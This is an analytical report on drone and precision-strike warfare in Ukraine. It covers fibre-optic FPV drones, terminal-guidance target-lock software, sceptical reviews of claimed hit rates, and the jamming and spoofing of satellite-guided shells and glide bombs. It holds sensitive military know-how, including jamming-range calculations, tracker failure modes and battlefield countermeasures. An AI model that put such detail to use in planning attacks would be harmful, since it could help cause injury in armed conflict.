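Ukraine caught up during 2025, approving more than 80 fibre-optic models within months. In an interview cited by Новости Mail's *В компании-разработчике КВН заявили об отсутствии у ВСУ успехов*, the chief designer of the KVN, a Russian fibre-optic drone, denied that Ukraine had made any technological breakthrough but conceded that Ukrainian fibre-optic drones had multiplied.

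**Range.** The fibre-optic cables of 2024 were 5 to 15 kilometres long. Captured Ukrainian spools from late 2025 held 20 to 25 kilometres, according to the KVN designer, and RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) cites recorded lengths of up to 50 kilometres. Kostiuk and colleagues attribute claims of 65 kilometres only to "selected reports". In November 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, said that Russia had begun flying the winged Molniya on fibre in several sectors. Слово и дело's *«Флэш» заявил, что на фронте рф применяет «Молнии» с управлением через оптоволокно* (2026) reports his estimate that it reaches 30 kilometres into Ukrainian territory, flying at about 50 metres, a height that makes it hard to spot on radar.

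Optical fibre adds weight to a drone. Standard fibre is a glass thread an eighth of a millimetre across, with a plastic coating that doubles its diameter. Those dimensions suggest a weight of roughly 70 grams a kilometre, or about 0.7 kilograms for 10 kilometres and 1.7 for 25. Even without the spool, the 25-kilometre length would weigh more than the heaviest warhead on the drones Jajcay flew. To compensate, makers can fit a larger frame or a smaller warhead. According to Schwennesen, Russian crews also reportedly pack explosive into the spool's hollow core, though the surrounding fibre dampens the fragments. Ukrainian engineers were trying to put electronics there instead.

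The extra load makes the drones slower and harder to control. An Azov officer with the call sign "Rishala" says in 24 Канал's *Не на оптоволокні* that the drones also struggle to climb and that the cable can break. But they work where terrain blocks radio, and the connection holds just above the ground, along trenches and inside buildings. They also suit ambushes, and Russian crews leave some waiting for a target to appear.

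Soldiers have gone back to physical defences against cable-guided drones. Rishala's side sends out mobile teams to shoot them down, which is easier because they fly low and slowly. 24 Канал's *Вони дуже маленькі* lists other defences, including nets, tunnels, smoke and cutting the cable. Russian crews sometimes use one drone to tear a hole in a net and fly a second through it.

Direction finders can't trace a fibre-optic drone to its pilot because there is no radio signal to follow. Its crew can also launch from low ground, because the link doesn't depend on height. In principle, someone could follow the cable from the target back to the launch point, but on fields that the Atlantic Council describes as littered with discarded fibre, they would first have to work out which strand was new.

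### How many drones use cable

Published figures allow only a rough estimate of the share of FPV drones that are fibre-optic. EMPR's *Ukraine Faces Optical Fiber Shortage* reports that Denys Shmyhal, Ukraine's former defence minister, said the country was supplying more than 50,000 fibre-optic drones a month. OBOZ.UA's *Россия наращивает производство дронов на оптоволокне*, citing the Institute for the Study of War, attributes an almost identical figure for Russia in 2025 to the head of Ushkuynik, a Russian drone developer. For 2026, Ukraine plans to make at least 3 million FPV drones and Russia 3.5 million, according to a Financial Times report summarised in UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*. If monthly output stayed at 50,000 in each country, fibre-optic drones would make up about 20 percent of Ukraine's FPV drones and 17 percent of Russia's.

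These percentages fit poorly with the Kyiv Independent's judgement that Ukraine relies far less on cable than Russia does, and fibre trade figures don't resolve the conflict. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger massive fiber optic cable shortage* puts Russian imports at 528,000 kilometres for August 2025, enough for some 21,000 spools of 25 kilometres. It also puts Russia's total for the year at about 60 million kilometres, or 200,000 spools a month. If none of this fibre went to telephone networks, the August figure would equip about 7 percent of planned FPV production and the annual figure nearly 70 percent. The article's August figure for Ukraine, 116 kilometres, would equip about five drones, so it must miss nearly all the fibre that arrives through intermediaries.

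Accounts from the front suggest that radio control remains at least as common as fibre-optic control. Rishala thought Russian forces near Dobropillia used radio-controlled FPV drones more often than fibre-optic ones, but warned that his side mostly finds the fibre-optic ones only by their cables or after shooting them down. In Фокус's *Вони економлять*, a company commander in Ukraine's 115th Brigade guessed that the Russians opposite him had five or six fibre-optic drones a day and were saving them for particular tasks.

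### The price of cable

The price of optical fibre for drones fell before rising sharply in early 2026. In Слово's *В Украине подешевели дроны с оптоволокном*, a Ukrainian supplier says that a spool with its signal chip fell from as much as $2,500 to $500 after a large Russian order led Chinese factories to expand production. The drone maker VYRIY later told the Ukrainian defence outlet Oboronka, in an article carried by EMPR, that the bend-resistant fibre drones need had risen from about $4 to $29 a kilometre in less than three months. Another manufacturer had already paid for a batch at $5 a kilometre when the Chinese factory demanded $20 more.

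According to the Kyiv Independent, a 50-kilometre spool of fibre that used to cost around $300 now costs around $2,500, while a whole radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. DroneXL (2026) checked the $2,500 figure against quotes of $33 to $35 a kilometre in March. At $35, the bare fibre costs $1,750, and winding, packaging, transport and the wartime markup could plausibly account for the rest.

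Drones are only one cause of the shortage. Ukraine's Defence Procurement Agency also blames AI data centres, which use large amounts of fibre. Russia's supply shrank as well. Its only fibre plant, in Saransk, has been offline since Ukrainian strikes in spring 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Forced to Rely on Chinese Optical Fiber Imports* (2026). VYRIY estimated that a new plant would cost about $60 million and take at least two years to reach stable production.

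Both armies therefore depend on China, which makes roughly 60 percent of the world's fibre-optic cable, according to Kyiv Post's *Price of Chinese Fiber-Optic Cable Doubles as Russia Doubles Down on Drones*. A Ukrainian trader told the Financial Times that Russia has the advantage because it buys centrally and in bulk, while hundreds of Ukrainian firms and middlemen bid separately. According to the Kyiv Independent, the price rise hurts Russia more because it invested more heavily in cable. Both may be right, since Russia could be the better buyer and still suffer more if it needs more cable.

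Some manufacturers are already turning back to radio or satellites. Before the October restrictions, Babenko calculated that 35 kilometres of fibre at $20 a kilometre cost $700, well above the price of a Starlink terminal.

### Cable or terminal guidance

The main alternative to maintaining the pilot's link to the drone is terminal guidance, in which software flies the drone the last stretch to a target the pilot has marked. It compares with cable as follows.

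| | Fibre-optic cable | Terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Added price | Rises with distance: about $290 for 10 km and $870 for 30 km at VYRIY's price | One module per drone, whatever the distance |
| Range | Length of the cable, up to about 50 km | That of the radio drone; lock-on at about 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in ideal conditions (CSIS) |
| Payload | Loses roughly 70 grams per km, plus the spool | Loses the weight of a module smaller than a bar of soap |
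| Human control | Pilot sees and steers until impact, and can break off | Pilot chooses the target but can't call off the attack if the link fails after lock-on |

Hit rates matter as much as purchase prices. CSIS's interviews suggest that automating the flight to the target raises the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At 15 percent, a $350 radio drone costs about $2,300 per hit. At 75 percent, a guided drone could carry a module costing up to $1,400 and still match that cost per hit. Assuming the same $350 airframe, a drone with 10 kilometres of cable would have to hit about 27 percent of the time to match the radio drone, and one with 30 kilometres about 52 percent. The real threshold is higher for long cables because they need a bigger drone.

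Terminal guidance and cable control cope with different kinds of jamming. A portable jammer that protects a vehicle out to 200 or 300 metres can't stop a drone that has already locked on at 1 kilometre. A stronger jammer may cut the radio link several kilometres out, before the pilot has found a target to mark. Terminal guidance can't help then, but a pilot controlling the drone by cable can keep searching.

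## Terminal guidance to a target a person has chosen

With terminal guidance, a pilot still flies the drone to the area, finds a target and marks it in the camera image. A function called target lock then follows the marked object. The drone will hit the pilot's chosen target only if the software stays on it, which may mean tracking it for half a minute or more.

### From the pilot's mark to the impact

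When the pilot marks an object, the software records what that patch of the picture looks like. It then searches each new video frame, about 30 a second, for the closest match near the object's last position. The drone steers by where the object appears in the picture, turning left if it drifts left. A drone that always points at a moving vehicle's current position ends up chasing it, so more advanced software would aim ahead of the vehicle. In March 2025, CSIS listed such prediction as an improvement still to come.

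All of this happens on board, and radio jamming does not affect a camera. Once the drone has a lock, it can continue toward the target even if it loses its operator link.

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, demonstrated its guidance module to CSIS. The pilot found a moving truck in an enlarged part of the picture and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and the software took over, with one algorithm tracking the truck and another flying the drone. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, kept refining the truck's outline.

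A video that Russian forces reportedly intercepted from a Ukrainian FPV drone shows a similar sequence in combat. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* relays an analysis of the video by Defense Express, a Ukrainian defence outlet. Early in the recording, the display repeatedly warns that the drone has lost its signal. After 56 seconds, it shows the system waiting for the pilot to confirm a target. Six seconds later, the message has changed from "Aim" to "Attacking", and the drone flies to the marked point without further commands.

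A pilot may also lose the link before marking a target, as the warnings early in that video suggest. The VGI-9 module partly solves this with a feature called cruise control. The pilot switches it on when jamming begins, and the drone holds its height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. This helps if the jammed area lies between the pilot and the target, but not if a powerful jammer is beside the target.

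### What the software follows

The simplest trackers follow a group of pixels that is lighter or darker than its surroundings or moves differently. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes such a tracker on Russia's Molniya attack drone. It follows a moving, high-contrast object that the operator has selected, but doesn't classify the object as a tank or a truck. This kind of tracker needs little computing power and can follow things that nobody trained it to recognise.

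A tracker with automatic target recognition instead uses software trained on labelled pictures of particular classes of object. The Ukrainian system ZIR has classes for infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, air defence systems, armoured vehicles and tanks. A pilot can choose one of the objects it has detected, and the software can use its training on that class to keep tracking it.

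| What happens | Contrast tracker | Tracker with automatic target recognition |
|---|---|---|
| The target disappears behind a tree | Searches near the last position and may attach itself to the tree or its shadow | Can find the target again when it reappears, or pick up another object of the same class |
| The target turns | Loses the match if its appearance changes quickly, or drifts onto the background | Copes better if its training pictures included that angle |
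| The target passes a similar object | May jump to the other object | May also jump, because both objects have the same label |

Designers can reduce these errors, for example by estimating where a hidden vehicle should reappear. But recognition alone can't distinguish two identical trucks. If the lock jumps from the marked truck to the one beside it, the drone attacks a vehicle that nobody chose. The drone would still be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, which depends on what the designers intended the weapon to engage.

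Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade, told CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, that targeting software often fails in cluttered surroundings. It has trouble with trees and sometimes mistakes the glint of a puddle for a vehicle. His operators therefore double-check automatic locks, which they can do only while they are receiving video. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in August 2025 that AI was in use almost everywhere but could make mistakes, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025).

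A commander in the National Guard's Typhoon drone unit, call sign "Michael", had tested target lock a couple of times, with inconclusive results. He said it worked, but only if the target stood out clearly from its background, which was especially difficult in summer. His account comes from an article by the technology journalist David Hambling, summarised in Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025). Hambling added that the software had difficulty following soldiers in woodland and that the low-resolution cameras on most FPV drones limited what it could do.

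The distance at which a drone can lock onto a target depends partly on its camera. With a 90-degree field of view, a picture taken from 1 kilometre away spans 2 kilometres of landscape. If the picture is 720 pixels wide, a 7-metre truck seen from the side covers only two or three pixels, compared with about 25 at 100 metres. Locking on at long range therefore requires a narrower field of view or a higher resolution than many FPV drones' cameras provide. CSIS notes that fitting a guidance module can mean replacing the analogue camera with a digital one.

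### How long a lock must hold

At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone flies nearly 28 metres a second. It covers 250 metres, the typical jamming radius of the portable Russian jammers that CSIS describes, in 9 seconds. A lock made 1 kilometre from the target, the average in combat, must hold for 36 seconds. Earlier systems locked on from 300 metres. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, said the software flew the last 100 to 1,000 metres, which takes 4 to 36 seconds at the same speed.

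In 36 seconds, a soldier walking at 5 kilometres an hour covers 50 metres, and a truck at 60 kilometres an hour covers 600. The truck's crew may jump out and run, in which case the drone destroys an empty vehicle. A civilian car may pull up beside the truck, or nearby soldiers may try to surrender. Even a tracker working perfectly will not respond to these changes, because it is designed only to follow the truck.

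The pilot can respond to such changes while the link works. VGI-9 lets the pilot make small corrections after lock-on, for example towards a tank's thinner armour, and CSIS reports that Ukrainian operators can override automatic functions. If the only obstacle is a jammer beside the target with a 250-metre radius, the pilot can watch and break off the attack during the first 27 of the 36 seconds, but nobody can do so during the last 9. Trees and hills may cut the link earlier as the drone descends, and a stronger jammer may cut it immediately after lock-on.

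Handing over later would leave more of the decision to the pilot. A lock at 300 metres has to hold for only 11 seconds, so less can change at the target. But the drone is then less than 2 seconds from the edge of the jamming zone, and a jammer slightly stronger than expected will cut the link before the pilot has marked the target.

How long a lock has to hold depends on the target's speed and direction. If a drone at 100 kilometres an hour chases a vehicle travelling at 80, the gap closes at only 20 kilometres an hour, and a lock made at 1 kilometre has to hold for three minutes. If the two approach head-on, it has to hold for 20 seconds. CSIS describes the same trade-off for human pilots, who have more time to react in a chase but little room for correction in a head-on approach. For an automatic tracker, a long chase also gives the vehicle more chances to pass behind trees or overtake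 a similar vehicle.

### Ukrainian guidance systems

Most published specifications come from the companies that sell these systems. The figures CSIS collected for its March 2025 study are among the most detailed.

| System | Stated performance | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| VGI-9 | Hits targets moving at up to 80 km/h | Reaches the vehicle but can't guarantee a particular point on it |
| ZIR | Locks on at 1 km, works autonomously up to 3 km away, hits to within about 90 cm | Targets no faster than 64 km/h; several weeks to a month to fit to a new drone model |
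| The Fourth Law's module | Follows a moving truck; costs $50 to $100 | FPV drones only at that time, with fixed-wing versions to follow |

Drone manufacturers told CSIS that VGI-9 was one of the most widely used targeting systems. The pilot must enter a PIN before each mission, so soldiers who capture the drone can't use its targeting function. ZIR comes with its own camera and computer. Its stated autonomous range is 3 kilometres, which would take 108 seconds to fly at 100 kilometres an hour. That would be a long time to follow one vehicle among others, and the company's figures don't include how often the system loses its target.

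*Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, published by Euromaidan Press, says that Ukraine's AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks, which makes the makers' speed limits look optimistic. That can't be true of every system, since Volkov's unit used a target lock to strike a vehicle about 20 kilometres from the launch point over a patchy link. However, hitting a truck on open ground in a demonstration is much easier than reliably hitting traffic on a tree-lined road.

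The Fourth Law's module, sold as the TFL-1, was already in serial production in 2025, and dozens of drone manufacturers were fitting it. The company's next step was a version that drops a bomb and then returns control to the pilot, so the crew can bring the drone home. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, published in August 2026, lists the TFL-1 among the systems in use, alongside the terminal guidance on F-Drones' LITAVR.

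NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian company, sells software that lets a pilot select a target through the drone's camera and then completes the flight. Its chief operating officer, Dmytro Vovchuk, told Reuters that by November 2024 the company had sold more than 15,000 units to drone manufacturers and delivered over 10,000 of them (*Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, The Christian Science Monitor). He could confirm that drones using the software had destroyed three tanks and many logistics targets. Jamming around the most valuable targets often prevented crews from confirming a strike on video. The hit rate is hard to estimate from these figures because Vovchuk didn't say how many of the delivered units had flown. *Palladyne AI and NORDA Dynamics Partner to Integrate Autonomous Swarming* (SatNews, August 2026) announced a plan to combine NORDA's terminal guidance with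 an American firm's swarming software.

The Hornet is a middle-strike drone made by Perennial Autonomy, a company owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Euromaidan Press puts its price at $5,000 to $12,000. Aktuálně.cz's *Pět metrů nad zemí a dvousetkilometrová rychlost. Tenhle dron odříznul Krym* summarised in June 2026 what Russian specialists had learned from the wreckage of several Hornets. The drone weighs 15 kilograms, including a warhead of up to 5 kilograms. It locks on with two cameras from about 500 metres and strikes at 200 kilometres an hour, so the lock has to hold for only about 9 seconds. It also has a radio control channel on frequencies that Russian tactical radios use, so the Russians can't jam it without jamming their own radios.

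Terminal guidance would be useful on the Hornet even without Russian jamming. El HuffPost reports that the drone communicates with its pilot through a Starlink terminal, and that its antenna can lose the satellites during a steep dive or a sharp turn. The link is therefore most likely to fail as the drone reaches its target. Jajcay's team found that terrain causes the same problem on FPV drones.

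Ukraine's security service also credited AI with part of Operation Spider's Web, which hit Russian airfields. In a statement quoted by Janes, it said that some drones lost their signal, switched to AI and continued along a planned route to a designated target, where the warhead detonated automatically. The service was describing its own operation and didn't say how many drones did this. Parked aircraft were a relatively easy target for such software because they are large and stationary, and planners can study them in advance.

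### Molniya and Lancet

Russia's two best-documented guided drones differ greatly in price. The Molniya, a fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood, first appeared in battlefield reports in May 2024. Bondar puts its initial cost at about $300, and that of a reconnaissance version with better optics and a satellite link at up to $5,000. The Lancet costs about $50,000. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and 400 Lancets.

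According to Bondar, all mass-produced versions of the Molniya have basic AI functions. If jamming cuts the link after the operator has locked on to a target, the drone continues its attack. Bondar argues that this makes electronic warfare largely ineffective in the final phase, so the Molniya resists it about as well as a fibre-optic drone does, without the weight of the cable.

Drones are still vulnerable to jamming earlier in the flight. razomua.media's *86 "Molniya" in January* reports that electronic warfare crews of Ukraine's 413th regiment suppressed 86 Molniya-type drones in January 2026, by the regiment's own count. That is a small number beside the 2,200 launches reported for September, but it covers only one regiment. Zelensky's adviser Beskrestnov reported in November 2026 that Russia had started flying the Molniya on fibre-optic cable, which it would have had little reason to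 do if homing had solved the problem of jamming.

Claims about the Lancet go back further and are less consistent. Its makers advertised the Lancet-3 as able to identify and engage targets autonomously, a claim that Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called unverified. From autumn 2023, videos of Lancet operators' screens often showed a moving box around the target and the words "target locked". Breaking Defense pointed out that such videos don't show whether the software is steering the drone or only highlighting the target for its operator. In February 2024, Hambling concluded that Russia had apparently switched the feature off. A year later, he wrote that its problems seemed to have been solved and that operators used it in about a third of attacks.

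More recent evidence is also disputed. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, released video of one striking a fast-moving Ukrainian naval drone, a Magura V7. Ukrainian technical specialists told CSIS that the manoeuvres in the video looked like those of a human pilot and would be hard to reconcile with an onboard algorithm. But a Lancet operator said in an interview that in the final phase he switches on a feature called "Ira", which then "takes over and does the job".

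Bondar connects "Ira" with IRRA, the image-analysis software on ZALA's civilian drones, and suggests they share an architecture. The similar names make this plausible, but IRRA's published functions are to spot and locate things like fires and pipeline faults, which is a different task from steering a drone into a moving vehicle. The operator's account is better evidence that some automatic guidance exists, though it came through media in a country at war. The Lancet may have a working target lock, and the operator in the Magura video may have chosen to steer by hand.

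### Where the 70–80 percent figure comes from

The best-known claim for terminal guidance is that it raises the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. CSIS published the claim in March 2025 and said several interviewees from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed with the figures. It did not say which interviewees agreed or how many missions the figures covered. Some of the companies it interviewed sell the guidance systems, and the military organisations were buying them.

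The claim also appears in two other forms in the same study. In the first, guided strikes are three to four times as likely to succeed. This fits only the upper end of the range for piloted drones, since an increase from 15 to 75 percent would be fivefold. In the second, crews need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This follows from the same percentages, so it is not separate evidence. At a success rate of 12 percent, a crew needs about eight drones per hit on average, and at 75 percent between one and two.

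An unnamed Ukrainian official gave Reuters similar figures in July 2024, saying that most FPV units hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time and new pilots as little as 10 percent. The official predicted that AI-operated drones could reach around 80 percent. By early 2025, developers claimed 80 percent for their products, according to Hambling. Michael, the Typhoon commander, disputed that this was an advantage, saying a skilled pilot with a well-configured drone could do as well.

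| Who gave the figure | Piloted drones | Guided drones | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, to Reuters, July 2024 | 30–50% for most units, as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% | Prediction |
| Interviewees, to CSIS, published March 2025 | 10–20% in general, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | 70–80% | Agreement among interviewees |
| Developers, via Hambling, March 2025 | Not given | 80% | Claim by the makers |
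| Michael, via Hambling, March 2025 | About 80% for a skilled pilot with good equipment | No rate given | A couple of inconclusive tests |

These figures are probably not independent. The official's figure was a forecast, so it can't confirm a result that others reported later. It may have influenced that result, since Ukrainian officials, soldiers and manufacturers talk to one another and the 80 percent figure was circulating months before the CSIS study appeared. There is no proof that the interviewees were repeating it, but none of them published data showing that they reached it separately.

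The hit rates for piloted drones are also uncertain. The Reuters story gives 30 to 50 percent for most units, while the CSIS study gives that range only for highly skilled pilots. Jamming may have worsened enough between the two to explain the difference, or the sources may have used different definitions. The estimated benefit of terminal guidance depends heavily on which figures are used. An improvement from 40 to 80 percent doubles the number of hits, while an improvement from 15 to 75 percent multiplies it by five.

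### What counts as a hit

CSIS doesn't define success, but says Ukrainian forces expect a guided drone to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a specific point. The drone is likely to hit a tank or trench somewhere. That accuracy may be enough against a truck or a group of soldiers on a road, and Michael considered such targets, along with cars and motorcycles, the most promising use of the software. But a tank may survive a hit on thick armour, so counting every impact by a guided drone as a success overstates their effectiveness most against targets that must be hit at a particular point.

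Jajcay's statistics from his FPV team allow a rough check. If terminal guidance had saved every drone lost to enemy jamming, his team's success rate would have risen from 43 percent to about 62 percent. Also counting hits that failed to explode would have brought it to 77 percent, so a rate of 70 to 80 percent is conceivable on that looser definition. But the calculation assumes that every jammed drone had already locked on when it lost its link, which is unlikely when long-range jammers are in use. Better steering might raise the rate further by preventing pilots' errors, but it can't prevent warhead failures.

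The success rate also depends on which attempts developers count. If they start counting when the software locks on, they leave out every drone that crashed, ran out of battery or lost its link on the way. If three in ten drones failed before lock-on, a 75 percent success rate after lock-on would mean that only about 53 percent of launches succeeded. The CSIS figure for piloted drones covers whole missions, so comparing it with a rate measured from lock-on would exaggerate the benefit of guidance.

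The choice of pilots could further exaggerate the software's apparent benefit. CSIS reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of nearly 2 million drones built that year. If commanders gave these scarce drones to their best crews, those crews would have hit 30 to 50 percent of their targets by hand, and the software would account for only part of the difference in hit rates. The targets may not have been typical either. Pilots can only lock on to something they can see clearly, so the guided attacks would include more vehicles on open roads and fewer soldiers under trees.

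Some selection may work in the opposite direction. Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Kateryna Chernohorenko, told Reuters that the armed forces were using AI systems in a targeted way in special operations. Vovchuk said that NORDA's software had made it worthwhile to attack jamming-protected targets that crews would otherwise have left alone. If units reserved guided drones for the most heavily defended targets, a simple comparison would understate how much the software helps.

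A fair test would have the same crews fly against similar targets with and without the software, with its use assigned at random and every launch counted. No one has published such a test. The evidence supports a benefit when jamming or terrain cuts the link after lock-on, but how much the software helps across all missions is unknown.

### Data from units in 2025 and 2026

Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry counted 819,737 video-confirmed drone hits in 2025. Units earn points for these hits, and can spend the points on equipment. The total doesn't include the number of launches or separate guided from piloted drones, so it can't be used to calculate a hit rate for either. It may also undercount guided attacks in particular, because a drone that loses its link before impact can't send back video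 of its own strike, and the crew needs a second drone to record it.

Loss figures don't show a benefit from AI guidance either. DroneXL wrote in October 2025 that AI had slowed Ukraine's drone losses without ending them, but its figure of roughly 10,000 a month matches Watling and Reynolds's estimate from 2023, before Ukrainian forces began buying guided drones.

Soldiers who use the systems make more modest claims about them than the manufacturers do. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who is now an analyst for the 413th Regiment, said in August 2026 that many Ukrainian drones had target lock. El HuffPost quotes him as calling it quite useful because operators often lose the signal shortly before impact, but he gave no hit rate.

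The figure reported for one Russian unit is far below 70 percent. *Russian Sparta Unit Used 100 Lancet UAVs, Hitting Only Three Targets* (Safronov, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the Sparta drone unit had launched about 100 Lancets on one sector of the front and hit three targets. The report comes from a Ukrainian outlet and covers a single unit. Even if it is accurate, interceptor drones, decoys or poor reconnaissance could explain the failures as easily as bad guidance could. It would still show that a target lock guarantees little when so much else can go wrong before the final approach.

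Purchasing decisions provide indirect evidence of how well guidance modules work. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that by September 2026, 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard were fibre-optic, up from about a fifth. National production figures suggest a share of only about 20 percent, so the Guard may be an exception. Still, if a module costing $50 to $100 reliably raised the hit rate to 70 or 80 percent, the Guard would have had less reason to choose a cable that adds several hundred dollars and limits the drone's range. Its units may have valued the cable because it keeps the pilot's picture clear all the way to the target, which helps the pilot find and identify the target as well as hit it.

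## Navigation when satellite signals are jammed

Terminal guidance helps a weapon only once its target is in sight. Most long-range drones and guided bombs use satellite navigation to cover the tens or hundreds of kilometres before that point. Satellite navigation also depends on radio, and its signals are far weaker than those a pilot uses to control a drone.

### Why satellite signals are easy to jam and spoof

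A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from how long signals from at least four satellites take to reach it. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up. Each one's main civilian signal is about as strong towards the Earth as that of a 500-watt transmitter radiating equally in all directions, but a receiver's antenna picks up only roughly a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a watt.

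A jammer needs little power to block satellite navigation. For a 10-watt jammer 10 kilometres from the receiver, the jamming-to-signal ratio is (10 / 500) × (20,000 / 10)², or 80,000 (49 dB). Receivers can recover a signal much weaker than the noise around it because they know its pattern in advance. But even a receiver that tolerated jamming 10,000 times as strong as the signal would fail within about 28 kilometres of this jammer, if nothing stood between them. In the earlier example, the same jammer cut a pilot's link at only 1.6 kilometres. A pilot can also move closer to the drone or change frequency, but the satellites stay in their orbits and transmit on published frequencies.

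Jamming is a bigger problem at higher altitudes. A hill may shield a drone at treetop level from a jammer, but a bomb gliding down from several kilometres up is in the line of sight of jammers over a wide area.

A spoofing transmitter imitates satellite signals with slightly altered timing, which can shift the position a receiver calculates. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so even tiny changes in timing can cause large errors. Civilian signals are easy to imitate because their format is public. Encrypted military signals are much harder to fake, but noise can still drown them out. The Kyiv Independent describes a Ukrainian system, Pokrova, that appears able both to jam and to spoof Russia's satellite navigation system, GLONASS. In January 2024, Ukraine's air force said that more than 20 of the 40-odd missiles in one Russian attack had failed to reach their targets,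 and credited electronic warfare with at least some of those failures.

### Excalibur shells and other Western weapons

The Excalibur is an American 155 mm artillery shell that steers itself to a set of coordinates by GPS. Ukrainian gunners received it in 2022 and hit targets 24 to 39 kilometres away. Its hit rate fell from above 50 percent in early 2023 to below 10 percent several months later, according to confidential Ukrainian assessments that The Washington Post obtained and described in a report carried by the Sun Journal. That drop raised the average number of shells needed per hit from fewer than two to more than ten.

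Other figures are similar. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress that the rate fell from 70 percent to 6 percent in six weeks, according to Isegoria's *the peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024). Kyiv Post cited an unnamed source who told the New York Times that one shell in 19 hit its target in the worst case. These low figures may all come from the same Ukrainian data.

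The Ukrainian assessments attributed the drop to GPS jamming, but cautioned that crews had fired far fewer shells later in the period and that many of the impacts went unobserved. Guided shells from other Western countries, including some that don't use GPS, also became less effective, and nobody has explained why, so jamming may not account for the whole drop.

It is also unclear how completely Ukraine gave up the Excalibur shell. According to the assessments, the army abandoned it in 2023, partly because each shot needed time-consuming calculations and programming. But Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026), in the RUSI study *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, list it among the weapons that gave Ukraine an advantage over Russian artillery at the end of 2023.

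Jamming affected other satellite-guided weapons less. The JDAM, an American guidance kit for bombs, arrived in February 2023, and within weeks bombs were missing by between 20 metres and 1.2 kilometres. The manufacturer supplied an improved version in May. Russian countermeasures then reduced the hit rate, which reached a low in July but stayed above 60 percent for much of the year. Jamming could make HIMARS rockets miss by 15 metres or more, which matters little against a large depot but is enough to put a rocket in the water beside a pontoon bridge. The American GBU-39 small bomb hit nearly 90 percent of the time. The assessments attribute this to its small size, which makes it harder to detect and intercept. That would help it get past air defences, but doesn't explain how it stayed accurate despite jamming.

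Some of Ukraine's responses to jamming involved no new guidance technology. Crews used drones to destroy known jammers before firing HIMARS. In January 2024, the military command asked for unguided M26 cluster rockets, which are immune to jamming and scatter small bombs over a wide area.

### How Russian guided bombs became more accurate

Russia's guided bombs went through the same decline and then partly recovered. Most are ordinary bombs fitted with UMPK, a kit that adds wings and satellite guidance. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Beyond the front line* (2025), they glide for tens of kilometres towards a point that an operator has programmed.

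In early 2025 Fighterbomber, an unofficial Telegram channel of the Russian air force, wrote that the golden era of Russia's glide bombs had been short. Euromaidan Press notes that the channel had previously claimed an accuracy of 5 metres. It now said that Ukrainian jammers saturated the front and that hitting one target took eight or even 16 bombs, according to Adevărul's *Cum au anihilat ucrainenii temutele bombe cu planare ale rușilor*. At about $25,000 each, that comes to $200,000 to $400,000 a target, excluding flights. The channel had little reason to exaggerate a Russian failure, unless it wanted to press for better equipment.

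In December 2026, the Ukrainian data journalists of Texty.org.ua reported that Russian bombs had become markedly more accurate. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) describes how they counted craters in satellite images and compared the number outside open fields with the number expected by chance. Ukrainian troops usually shelter in the belts of trees between fields, so accurate bombs should land there more often. Near Selydove in June 2025, the journalists found 704 craters, of which 285 were outside fields. About 218 would be expected there by chance, which gives a ratio of 1.3. Near Huliaipole from May to July 2026, the ratio ranged from nearly 2 to 3.5.

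If Russian crews aimed every bomb at something outside the fields, and the misses fell at random, the Selydove numbers suggest that only about 14 percent of the bombs, or one in seven, landed where they were meant to. This is close to Fighterbomber's figure of eight bombs per target.

The 2026 ratios are harder to interpret because they depend on the landscape as well as the aim. About 31 percent of the Selydove area lay outside fields, so even perfect aim there could not have produced a ratio above 3.2. The Huliaipole area must therefore have had more open land. If only 12 percent of an area lies outside fields, bombs no more accurate than those of 2025 would give a ratio of 2. The journalists stress that their measure is indirect, because they don't know what the Russians were aiming at.

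A soldier on the Zaporizhzhia front told Texty that in 2024 and 2025 Russian glide bombs mostly fell in fields and he could sleep through an attack, but that they now come four or eight at a time and are much more accurate. By contrast, *Russia's glide bombs are wildly inaccurate* (Aris, 2026) argued in August that Russia makes up for poor aim with numbers and had launched 8,385 glide bombs in July. Both may be right, since the bombs could be much more accurate than in 2025 and still miss often.

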